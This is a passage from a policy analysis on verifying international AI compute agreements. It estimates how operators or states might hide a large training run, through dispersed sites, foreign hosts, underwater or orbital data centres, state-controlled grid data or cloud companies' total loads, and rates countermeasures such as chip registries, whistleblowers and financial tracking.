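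This assumes that the screen flags half of the hidden sites, which is optimistic at 1 MW. Inspectors who found a site would still have to show that it was part of a larger run. But each site gives inspectors another chance to catch the operator, and the chips, network records and staff at one site could lead them to the others.

### Which countermeasures would work?

For the smallest sites, a verifier would need evidence other than electricity. Rahman rates six possible measures:

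| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limits on unregistered memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
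| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are Rahman's judgement rather than test results, but the reasoning behind most of them is sound. Internet traffic reveals little because providers can't read encrypted data and each site needs less than 40 Mbps, which is below the average American upload speed. Sites can also vary when they send their data. Limiting everyone's internet speed would raise the cost of a hidden run, but few governments would accept the damage to ordinary users.

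A chip registry targets the operator's main weakness, the extra chips that an inefficient run needs. Known servers could also check roughly where registered chips are by sending them coded messages and timing the replies, which can't travel faster than light. If thousands of chips stopped replying, that would be a warning. But current chips lack this feature and many can't have it added later, so for years an operator could still fill a network with older chips.

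The draft treaty measures sites only by computing speed, so an operator could choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed and train a larger model at each site. Rahman proposes closing this gap by also requiring registration of sites with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about 50%, and the operator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

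Financial records are more useful for detecting large runs. A hidden run using as much computation as Meta's Llama 3.1, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would need about $441 million of hardware. Money-laundering investigators already look for large payments split into smaller ones to avoid reporting rules, and they could look for chip purchases split the same way. A $1.6 million purchase would be much harder to pick out.

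The risk of exposure by a whistleblower also grows with the number of sites. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, 75,000 chips spread over 4,700 sites would have about 36 hardware failures a day. Suppose each technician looks after 20 sites and has a 1% chance each year of reporting the operation. With 235 technicians acting independently, the chance that at least one reports it within two years is 99%. The 34-site run would need only two technicians, which lowers the chance to 4%. The staffing and reporting figures are invented, and some technicians might not know what the machines were for, but a large network would still be more likely to be reported than a small one under most reasonable assumptions.

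Inspectors would have to coordinate their visits, since a run that tolerates the loss of a site could continue while they inspected sites one by one. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 nuclear inspections a year from 2011 to 2022. A similar quota would be far too small to cover 4,700 sites, so inspectors would depend on a tip or a purchase record to find the first one.

### Could anyone own so many chips unnoticed?

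In Transformer, Heim and Pilz respond to fears about dispersed training by arguing that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, even across several sites. A government could track what those companies buy. Cloud providers also know which customers rent large amounts of computing power, and could share that information to catch a customer who splits a run among several providers.

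This argument is strong for runs that compete with those of the leading companies. Even the inefficient 10^26 FLOP run would need $3.8 billion of hardware, and few private buyers could spend that much without attracting attention from suppliers, banks or tax authorities.

The chips would be easier to hide among ordinary sales. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, one supplier ships 75,000 H100-equivalents in less than four days. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A verifier who watched only the leading developers would therefore miss a great deal of capacity.

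The argument is weakest at the low thresholds in the strictest treaty proposals. The 10^25 FLOP run needs only about 540 H100-equivalents, and thousands of companies could afford the $31 million of hardware. A small start-up could afford a 10^24 FLOP run. A state could afford any of the three runs, buy chips through many agencies and front companies, and keep the financial records from foreign investigators.

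## Does moving a run to another country put it out of reach?

Governments can search financial and chip records most easily at home, so an operator might place a run in a foreign country that doesn't ask about large electrical loads. The operator's own government can't order a foreign utility to hand over its billing data. But the operator may still have to declare the run. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to models offered in the EU wherever the developer trained them. Moving the run also leaves other evidence in place, and 380 MW is a much larger share of most countries' electricity than of America's.

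### What evidence crosses the border?

AI chip exports leave some of the most useful records. On paper, the United States requires a licence to send its most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), officials enforce this only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in China or other places on a restricted list. Mondaq reports that officials confirmed in May 2026 that suppliers need a licence to send these chips to a Chinese company's data centre in any country, including Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Malaysia.

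A licence controls who receives the chips, but an operator can rent chips that someone else imported legally. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that this worried her more than smuggling. At the time, cloud companies had no legal duty, even in the United States, to investigate their customers in depth, and a customer could hide behind a shell company. Still, a cloud company would have a contract and records of payments and usage for the run. A customer renting 290,000 H100-equivalents would be one of its largest, so the company would have strong commercial reasons to find out who was paying.

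Network traffic is weaker evidence, because a run at one foreign site exchanges little data with the outside world and the finished model can be moved on a few hard drives. Staff are harder to hide, because a large run needs specialists who may have to travel, and any of them could report it. Satellites can photograph a foreign site as easily as a domestic one.

### Four possible hosts

The table compares four countries. Two already host large data centres for foreign companies, one has ambitious plans, and one has a much smaller industry.

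| Host | Data-centre capacity | Who holds the electricity data | What the public can see | US conditions on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 36 data centres of all kinds, with connections for 4.5 GW | TNB, the national utility, and the Energy Commission | Total data-centre load, updated regularly | Licence for Chinese-owned buyers; some companies in the region blacklisted |
| UAE | First 200 MW of a planned 5 GW AI project due in 2026 | State-controlled utilities | Planned capacity | No licence for the government and ten named companies; licence for others |
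| Saudi Arabia | Deals for tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2025 | State-controlled utility | Announced deals | Licence |
| Kazakhstan | Small; a national AI supercomputer opened in 2025 | State-controlled grid operator | National totals | Licence |

Malaysia publishes the most data on data centre electricity use. The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026) reports that data centres drew 1.05 GW in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Focus Malaysia's *Data centres power up Malaysia’s electricity demand outlook into 2026* gives figures of 503 MW for June 2025 and 710 MW for September. Nobody can identify a site from these national totals, but TNB, the electricity utility, has the bills for each site.

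A verifier with the government's help could visit all 36 operating data centres. The average one draws about 30 MW, so a site drawing 380 MW would stand out. But Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* reports another 23 under construction, with a combined 3.8 GW. The existing sites also use less than a quarter of their connection capacity, so an operator at one of the largest could add much more load without requesting a new connection, and TNB would learn of it only from its meters.

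Malaysia's published totals may also become less complete. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026), new data centres must now show they have their own power and water before connecting to the grid. The Star's *Citaglobal, TNB Genco team up for TIZA AI data centre park* (2026) describes a proposal for up to 1,300 MW of off-grid power at an AI data-centre park in Pahang, more than three times what the reference run needs. That load might not appear in TNB's sales figures, but the state would almost certainly know about it because one of the partners is TNB's own generation company.

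The UAE's project is much larger than anything in Malaysia. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 1 GW data centre as the start of a 5 GW campus. Egan (2025) reports in *Global Compute and National Security* that the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The reference run would need well under a year's worth of those chips.

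Since July 2026, UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, have been able to receive these chips without a licence. Eight American companies and two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42, can also do so, though the Emirati companies' approval expires in April 2027 unless the US extends it. Any other company has to apply for a licence, so a newcomer would struggle to build a large site quietly. A run by the UAE government, however, might involve no licence application. American companies would offer some check on the approved sites, since they were expected to operate about 80% of the computing capacity going to the country.

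An episode in the UAE suggests that distance provides little secrecy. In April 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran released a video with a map of the 1 GW site. The location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It is not publicly known whether Iran's source was a satellite image or an informant. Iran also already knew that the project existed, so locating it was much easier than finding an undeclared site would be.

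The attacks may make later sites harder to inspect from above. Officials are considering spreading the rest of the campus across the country and putting some of it underground or inside mountains. Protection from missiles is a good reason to bury a data centre, so a verifier could no longer treat a buried one there as suspicious in itself.

### How conspicuous is 380 MW on a national grid?

The table compares the reference run with electricity demand in seven countries. The UAE figure is calculated from Zanon's estimate in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) that the full 5 GW campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The Malaysian figure is the government's projection for 2027, reported in The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). The other figures are rough annual averages.

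| Country | Demand | Reference run on H100s (380 MW) | Same run on the best chips of late 2026 (100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 2.2 GW | 17% | 4.5% |
| Kazakhstan | 14 GW | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| UAE | 20 GW | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Malaysia | 22.5 GW | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Saudi Arabia | 50 GW | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| United States | 490 GW | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| China | 1,200 GW | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Adding the reference run to Iceland's grid would take years of planning and probably a new power station. Even a 2% increase in demand is serious for a grid operator, who has to find extra generation and keep it running for 100 days. In the United States or China, the same load would be hidden by daily changes in demand, and only local records would show it.

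If the reference run moved to Malaysia, officials would probably notice the added load but might not suspect anything. Data centres used an average of 7% of the country's electricity in 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). If that corresponds to about 1.05 GW, adding the 380 MW run would raise their share to roughly 9.3%. That matches the record share for one week in August, which the head of the Energy Commission discussed publicly a few weeks later. The commission attributed the record to the extra cooling that data centres needed in hot weather. Malaysian data centres also add about 200 MW of load every quarter, so the run would equal only about six months of ordinary growth.

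After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, many miners moved to Kazakhstan, some without registering. Demand rose so quickly that the country ran short of electricity, and in early 2022 the grid operator cut the miners off. Kazakhstan had weak rules for mining sites when they arrived, but its grid was too small to absorb them unnoticed.

A country with weak rules may therefore be a poor place to hide a run, at least if its government is willing to look and to share what it finds. If the government is helping the operator, the run's large share of grid demand matters much less, because foreign verifiers may never see the data. The argument is also weaker for a run on the best chips of late 2026, since its 100 MW would be less than 1% of demand in every country in the table except Iceland.

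### How did earlier arrangements come to light?

Several companies have obtained chips or computing through third parties despite export controls. Egan cites China's Huawei, which used a shell company to get a large number of chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC had not checked its customer properly. The arrangement came to light in October 2024, after analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside, but Huawei already had the chips by then.

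A second case began with an anonymous tip. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Officials said the servers were worth about $390 million and may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore's government said at the time that it didn't know whether Malaysia was the final destination. The servers' value is close to the $441 million of hardware that Rahman estimated a hidden run the size of Llama 3.1 would need.

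The case closest to a hidden training run involved rented chips, not smuggled ones. In June 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing data for training AI models. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. Carrying the data by hand avoided a large, slow internet transfer that would have left a record.

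If each server held eight H100s, the 300 servers would draw about 3 MW and could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That much computation would be far above the strictest treaty proposal's threshold, but the load is only about as large as the biggest site that Clymer's satellite program missed. Electricity data would have been nearly useless here, especially if the servers shared a building with other customers.

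Investigators uncovered all three arrangements through a laboratory examination, a tip and journalists' sources, not through electricity use. The cases are a biased sample, since successful arrangements stay out of the news. But they show that an operator can move hundreds of millions of dollars of hardware across borders before anyone intervenes.

Governments have since tightened their controls. The Straits Times reports that the US has blacklisted some companies in Southeast Asia over fears of smuggling to China, and that Malaysia has promised to tell data centres not to host those companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This makes renting openly riskier for a known company, but a new shell company wouldn't be on the list.

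### Would an underwater site escape the grid?

Putting a data centre under the sea doesn't usually take it off a national grid. Most of the underwater data centres that Teague and colleagues examined draw power through a cable from shore, or probably would, so the utility on land would still see the load. One exception, near Shanghai, gets more than 95% of its power from an offshore wind farm, but it is only partly submerged and was drawing just 2.3 MW in May 2026.

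Microsoft's Project Natick put 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, in a capsule that drew 240 kW. The reference run would need almost 1,600 capsules of that power. Teague and colleagues assume that an operator could build 2 MW capsules, which is more than anyone has verifiably put fully underwater. The run would still need 190 of them.

Fewer than 1% of Natick's servers failed in two years, about one-eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule held dry nitrogen and no technicians were inside to bump into anything. But these were ordinary servers, and a training cluster has thousands of optical connections that need cleaning, reseating or replacing by hand. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, each 2 MW capsule in the reference run would have an unexpected interruption about every 33 hours. Technicians can't repair the current designs without raising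 the whole capsule.

The operator could install many spare chips and connections and leave failed ones in place. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could do this, though it would take a lot of money and time. Without these spares, ships would have to keep returning to the site, and satellites could see them.

Construction would attract attention even sooner. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the shipyards that could make the pressure vessels are large and well known. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the heavy power cable. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and a radar satellite can spot one that has switched off its transmitter, even at night or through cloud. Tracking ships this way works only if someone is watching at the time, so monitors might never notice a cable laid before an agreement took effect.

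Once the site was running, a verifier might be able to detect it by sound. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up the hum from about 5 to 20 km away. A country's territorial waters extend 22 km from its coast, so a foreign verifier would probably have to place the microphone inside them, secretly or by agreement. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms also hum at these frequencies, so the verifier would need a sonar image or an inspection to identify the source.

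### Could a run take place in orbit?

A data centre in orbit would run on solar power and need no grid, fuel or host country, but it would cost far more than one on land. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, uses a public cost model to estimate that 1 GW of computing capacity would cost about $135.6 billion over five years in orbit and $16.6 billion on land, excluding chips. If costs scale with power, the reference run's 380 MW would cost about $52 billion in orbit and $6 billion on land.

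Companies are pursuing orbital data centres anyway. In February 2026, US regulators accepted for review a SpaceX application for up to a million data-centre satellites. China is building a constellation of computing satellites with possible military uses. Much cheaper launches and lighter satellites could eventually bring costs in orbit down to those on land, but the model shows this only under ambitious assumptions for 2040.

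Even if the price fell, a large orbital site would be hard to hide. At the model's figure of 27 kW per satellite, the reference run would need about 14,000 satellites, weighing more than 10,000 tonnes in total. Other countries would see the launches, and they already use radar to track thousands of much smaller objects in orbit.

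## What can outsiders learn when the state controls the grid data?

A government that owns its utilities, or can give them orders, can keep a training run's electricity records from its rivals without moving the run overseas or into orbit. Foreign analysts then see only the grid data it chooses to publish, mostly national and regional totals in which a 380 MW load is too small to pick out.

The government can withhold a site's data, release it late or falsify it. Delay matters because the reference run takes only 100 days and could end before the data is released. Shanghai, for example, published its 2025 electricity figures on May 26, 2026, about five months after a run ending in December would have finished. Falsification is plausible because only the state and its utilities can read the meters, but there is no well-known proven case of a government falsifying grid records to hide a single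 site.

### What China publishes and what it keeps

Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver most of China's electricity, so they hold the meter readings that would identify a large site. Industrial companies and major organisations in other sectors also report their energy use directly to the National Bureau of Statistics of China, which publishes the main results monthly and annually. The Chinese government could compare the two sets of records to look for a hidden domestic training run, but a foreign verifier has neither set.

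New rules on energy data took effect on July 1, 2026. CTILS's *New Data Security Management Measures in China's Energy Sector* (2026), written by two lawyers, explains that they sort the data into three tiers:

- **Core data** has wide coverage, high precision or large scale, and could directly affect political security if someone misused it.
- **Important data** could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked.
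- **General data** is everything else, usually including data that affects only one organisation.

A company needs a government security assessment before it can send important data abroad. It isn't clear whether one data centre's load counts as important data, because it concerns a single organisation but may be very precise. Companies draw up their own lists of important data, which officials review. The energy regulator issued a classification guide on June 30, according to Trivium China's *State releases new data classifications for energy industry* (2026).

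For a secret government project, the tiers hardly matter, because China's state-secrets law also applies. According to the English text in GMT8 Press' *National Energy Administration* (2025), the rules extend that law to data that becomes secret only when combined. They also require provincial officials and state energy companies to get better at monitoring the risk that people will piece together sensitive information from public sources, as outside analysts do.

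Any government has good reasons to protect its grid data, so a verifier can't treat a refusal to share it as evidence in itself of a hidden training run. China Energy News (2025), for example, describes attackers using leaked engineering data from a power station in a cyberattack that caused a large regional blackout.

China should come to know more about its own computing. Its industry ministry plans to monitor all computing power automatically, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2026). The resulting records could be very useful to inspectors under an agreement, but only if China shared them and let the inspectors check them against the hardware.

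### What do American utilities keep confidential?

The United States publishes more about its grid, but even there outsiders rarely see an individual customer's load. Utilities generally keep bills confidential, and data-centre developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project. Federal law exempts "critical electric infrastructure information", such as detailed engineering data on substations, from freedom-of-information requests. The federal energy regulator can share this information with people who have a valid need and sign an agreement, but a rival state's analysts probably wouldn't qualify.

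Military bases and national laboratories are even harder to see into. A large base often takes its power through a few main meters, so even the utility may know only the total for the whole base. In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Paducah in Kentucky. Both sites once enriched uranium, which takes a lot of electricity, and both have a long history of secrecy. At Oak Ridge, the federal government also owns the main power supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority.

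The department announced these plans publicly, and a data centre there need not be secret. But a foreign analyst who noticed 380 MW of new load at Oak Ridge would struggle to tell how much of it came from the announced project.

Most American sites are not on guarded federal land and are easier to investigate. Opponents of a project can sue, request its permit records and hire a plane to fly over it, as xAI's opponents did in Memphis. Nobody could safely do the same at a secret site in China, so a Chinese verifier studying the United States would usually have more evidence than an American verifier studying China.

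### Would the run show up in published totals?

National totals can't reveal the reference run, which would be only about 0.08% of American demand and 0.03% of China's. China used 10,368 billion kWh in 2025, an average load of 1,184 GW, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). In July, China's electricity industry association expected demand to grow by 5% to 6% in 2026, but growth over the first ten months was 3.7%, according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026). If the year ends at that rate, the forecast will have been too high by at least 135 billion kWh, enough for about 150 reference runs.

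Two narrower Chinese figures are more promising. One is Shanghai's total, from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026). The other is the national total for "internet data services", which Xinhua reports as 9.9 billion kWh for October 2026.

| Published total | Average load | Reference run on H100s (380 MW) | Same run on the best chips of late 2026 (100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
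| Shanghai, 2025 | 23.8 GW | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Chinese internet data services, October 2026 | 13.3 GW | 2.9% | 0.8% |

The reference run would account for 2.9% of the electricity used by Chinese data services, but it would still be hard to notice because the sector is growing so fast. The sector's electricity use in October was 34.7% higher than a year earlier, an increase of about 3.4 GW. At that pace, it adds the equivalent of the reference run about every 40 days. The sector's average load also fell by roughly 300 MW between September and October, probably because the weather was cooler. The run would appear in this category only if officials counted it there.

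Outsiders can sometimes detect a large lie from published totals. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note that economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth was exaggerated. Hiding the reference run would take a far smaller lie. If China's grid loses about 5% of its electricity as heat in wires and transformers, which is typical for a modern grid, the loss is around 59 GW, more than 150 times the run's load.

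### Stealing the data or measuring the grid

Wasil and colleagues were early to describe how a verifier could monitor energy use without the host's records, either by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using devices to measure activity on the grid directly. They warn that estimates of computation based on such rough measurements may catch only large violations, and that detecting smaller ones would need more precise methods.

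Stolen records would be the better evidence if they were genuine, because they could show a single customer's load over time. But the host might discover the leak and close it, or feed false data through it. A state that obtained the records might also refuse to share them with an international body for fear of exposing its source, making it harder to persuade others that a violation had happened.

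A measuring device doesn't rely on the host state's honesty, but its location limits what it can detect. Close to the line that feeds a site, it could estimate the current from the magnetic field around the wires, though someone would have to place it inside the host state's territory. A device at an ordinary wall socket is much easier to place, but it measures the voltage and frequency of a network that serves millions of customers. It might register the sudden loss of a large power station. It would be very unlikely to isolate one data centre that draws power steadily or raises its load slowly.

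Wasil and colleagues list two evasions: masking the data centre's energy use and putting the data centre inside a power plant. The second could work well. A coal plant typically uses 5% to 8% of its output to run its own pumps, fans and pollution controls, which is 250 to 400 MW at a 5,000 MW plant. The reference run would roughly double the plant's own use, and none of its electricity would have to pass through the public grid. Cooling towers, guards, heavy electrical equipment and exhaust would not look unusual at a power plant. A verifier could still compare the fuel the plant burned with the electricity it sent out, but the state would control both records.

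More recent proposals rely less on electricity. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that US intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing and how they use it. It suggested using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and tracking of the chip supply chain. The list doesn't include grid data, though an agency could obtain it through intercepted communications or human sources.

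IFP gives two reasons for starting now. Meters and other checks at declared sites are worth little unless each side is confident that the other has no large undeclared sites. Those checks also may not be ready when governments want an agreement, since by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology. In that case, intelligence agencies would have to do much of the verification.

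### How the CIA measured a secret Soviet uranium plant

American analysts have reconstructed a secret power grid before. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union enriched uranium at plants that used enormous amounts of electricity. The more power a plant used, the more material it produced, so the CIA wanted to know how much power was reaching the nuclear sites in the Urals. The Soviet government kept the region's electricity data secret. It had built its nuclear cities deep in forests and left them off maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

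Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves solved the problem. Reeves had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston. In August 1958, he showed Lowenhaupt a photograph of the control room for the Urals grid, from the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. A diagram of power stations, lines and substations covered the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the edges of the diagram were missing.

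Reeves worked out the diagram from its layout. He recognised one long panel as a hydroelectric station because its power lines matched a drawing in a Soviet trade journal. He used other published reports to find where those lines went, and so identified the substation at the far end and then the stations connected to it. A British delegation had visited two power stations in 1957, and the number of generators it reported at each matched the symbols on the panels.

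A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of a power line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from the power station where the line began and ended up at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the uranium plant, instead of Sverdlovsk. Photographs from spy balloons showed the paths cut through the forest for other lines. In all, he used at least 103 items from the Soviet press, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

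By April 1959 he had estimates for three sites. In July, a U-2 spy plane photographed the area.

| Site | Reeves's estimate | Result of the U-2 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium plant, Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW, ±15% | Estimate about 10% too high |
| Plutonium site, Kyshtym | 150 MW, ±30% | Clouds covered the site |
| Unidentified site near Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Substations as predicted; the site made and stored nuclear weapons |

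This result shows that outsiders can sometimes learn about a site's power use even when the state keeps grid data secret. But Reeves's task was easier than finding a hidden training run, because he already knew roughly where the nuclear sites were and needed only to measure their power use. The uranium plant was also a large part of the local system. CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* put the region's available capacity at about 6,500 MW, and the plant's load equaled about 15% of that.

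An estimate could also come too late. Reeves's took eight months, which was fast enough for a plant that ran for years, but the reference run would have been over in less than half that time. Today, better satellite images would speed up the work, and current AI models could search the technical press far faster than one engineer. But smaller loads would still be hard to estimate. Reeves could give only an upper limit for the site whose load was closest to that of the reference run on the best chips of late 2026.

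Analysts could also infer less about AI training from an accurate power figure than they could about uranium enrichment. They could convert megawatts into enriched uranium fairly directly, but the computation a megawatt supports depends on the chips. A 10% error in the power estimate would matter much less than not knowing which chips the site held.

### How much AI computing does China have?

A 2026 argument about China's computing power showed how little outsiders know. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), reprinted from the *South China Morning Post*, reported that China might have a "dark pool" of computing. It compared an official total of 1,882 exaflops (1,882 billion billion operations per second) with China's machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers.

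Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, announced the official number at a press conference on April 21, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). World Internet Conference (2026) adds that the figure is for FP16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. The Top500 tests computers on 64-bit numbers, which take much more work to process. It also lists only machines whose owners submit results, and China has stopped submitting its best ones.

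The Star acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. Converted to the Top500's standard, China's total would be 120 to 230 exaflops, roughly 400 to 700 times the figure on the list. Even that gap doesn't measure secret computing, because few ordinary AI data centres appear in the ranking.

At an H100's peak 16-bit speed, 1,882 exaflops is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* independently reaches a very close figure, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, by adding up the chips that China bought legally, smuggled in or made itself. Chinese companies' access to computers abroad adds another million, for a total of 2.8 million (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million).

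So the official figure looks believable, and the "dark pool" came mostly from comparing different things. But the agreement may be partly luck, because the two counts use different number formats and may not cover the same chips or dates. The official total has also kept growing, reaching 2,592 exaflops by the end of September, according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors* (2026).

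A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's AI services and training would need, also came to 2.8 million. The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 20% of the chips are working at any moment. At 10% it would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The writer admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

The width of these ranges matters more to a verifier than the central figure. The range for the chip count is 3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for ten reference runs at once. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone amounts to enough chips for almost four. Outsiders can be fairly confident about the rough size of China's AI industry without knowing whether one such run is missing from their count.

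Electricity data can't narrow the range of estimates. The 13.3 GW that Chinese data services drew in October could power about 10 million H100-equivalents at 1.3 kW each, far more than even the highest estimate. But much of that electricity goes to ordinary computing. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* also reports that estimates of the country's data-centre demand in 2025 differ by a factor of two. The million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use abroad don't appear in China's electricity figures.

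## Can a training run be lost in a cloud company's total load?

The largest technology companies run enormous declared data centres, so a training run inside one needs no secret building or private power plant. The operator has to hide only what the chips are doing. Electricity totals reveal very little about that, even when a verifier is checking one company with known sites rather than a whole country. The evidence that could settle it is in the company's own records, so detection depends heavily on whether the company is hiding the run itself or being deceived by a customer.

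### What can a company's electricity total show?

A busy chip draws power whatever job it is running. Suppose a company has 1,000 MW of AI computing, with 300 MW on training and 700 MW on inference. If it switched to 700 MW on training and 300 MW on inference, its monthly total could stay the same. Training may draw somewhat more power per chip, but a verifier would need to know how many chips were running, and of what kind, to use that difference. The total also includes power for ordinary cloud work, such as storing files and hosting websites.

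The reference run's 900 GWh is also small beside the annual electricity use of large technology companies. Google's data centres used 42 terawatt-hours (TWh; 1 TWh is 1,000 GWh) in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 37 TWh for the year to June 2025. Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) gives 18.4 TWh for 2024. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports a 35% rise the following year, which implies about 24.9 TWh.

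Amazon doesn't publish its electricity use, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026), but its water use allows a rough estimate. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon's data centres withdrew about 2.5 billion gallons of water in 2025, at 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour. If both figures cover the same sites, those sites used about 79 TWh of electricity, an average load of 9 GW. That may be too high, because S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) puts the computing capacity Amazon built for itself at just over 7.2 GW in early 2026. Leased sites might explain the difference.

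| Company | Latest annual use | Growth over the year before | Reference run on H100s | Same run on the best chips of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Perhaps 79 TWh | Unknown | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Google (data centres) | 42 TWh | 11.7 TWh | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | 37 TWh | 7.2 TWh | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Meta | 24.9 TWh | 6.5 TWh | 3.6% | 0.9% |

Even if Amazon used only half as much electricity as estimated, the run would be just over 2% of its total. Growth makes the run even harder to pick out, because Google's load alone grew in 2025 by as much as 13 reference runs would use.

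The figures also arrive late. In July 2026, Microsoft published its total for the year that began in July 2024. A reference run that started at the beginning of that year would have finished 21 months before anyone outside the company could see the total.

Outside accountants don't check whether a company's energy total includes a large training run. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* covers the 44 TWh of energy, including fuel, that Google's parent company Alphabet used in 2025. The accountants reviewed whether Alphabet had calculated the amount properly, and had no reason to ask what the computers were doing.

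Rules that required companies to report the energy they use for training separately would help a little, but a company hiding a run could leave it out of its report. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies face few if any such requirements. It notes one possible exception, the EU's AI Act, which some lawyers read as requiring developers to report a model's known or estimated energy use to the AI Office.

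### How much of one campus would the run fill?

Annual totals understate the share of a run that lasts only 100 days. During the run, its 380 MW would equal about 8% of Google's average load, 9% of Microsoft's or 13% of Meta's. The share would be far larger at a single site. The table uses the two biggest locations in each of Microsoft's and Meta's published lists.

| Location | Annual use | Average load | Reference run on H100s (380 MW) | Same run on the best chips of late 2026 (100 MW) |
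|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boydton, Virginia (Microsoft) | 3.11 TWh | 355 MW | 107% | 28% |
| Des Moines, Iowa (Microsoft) | 2.15 TWh | 246 MW | 155% | 41% |
| Prineville, Oregon (Meta) | 1.73 TWh | 197 MW | 193% | 51% |
| Altoona, Iowa (Meta) | 1.59 TWh | 180 MW | 211% | 55% |

On H100s, the run would have needed more power than any of these locations drew on average, even though each of Microsoft's "locations" can include several data centres. So a run that goes unnoticed in the company's total load could still account for the entire load of a campus. At the newest campuses, its share would be smaller. Judging by gas deliveries, the plant that powers xAI's Colossus 2 was producing about 1,320 MW in late November 2026, and the reference run would be 29% of that.

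Site-level figures are therefore much more useful than company totals. In 2024, the largest rise in electricity use at any site Meta owned was 353 GWh, at Prineville, so a reference run on newly installed chips would have stood out. But Meta reports a single figure for all its leased data centres, and that figure rose by 882 GWh, almost exactly the electricity use of one reference run. Nobody has suggested that a hidden run caused this rise, but it shows how much ordinary growth can occur in a category that outsiders can't break down.

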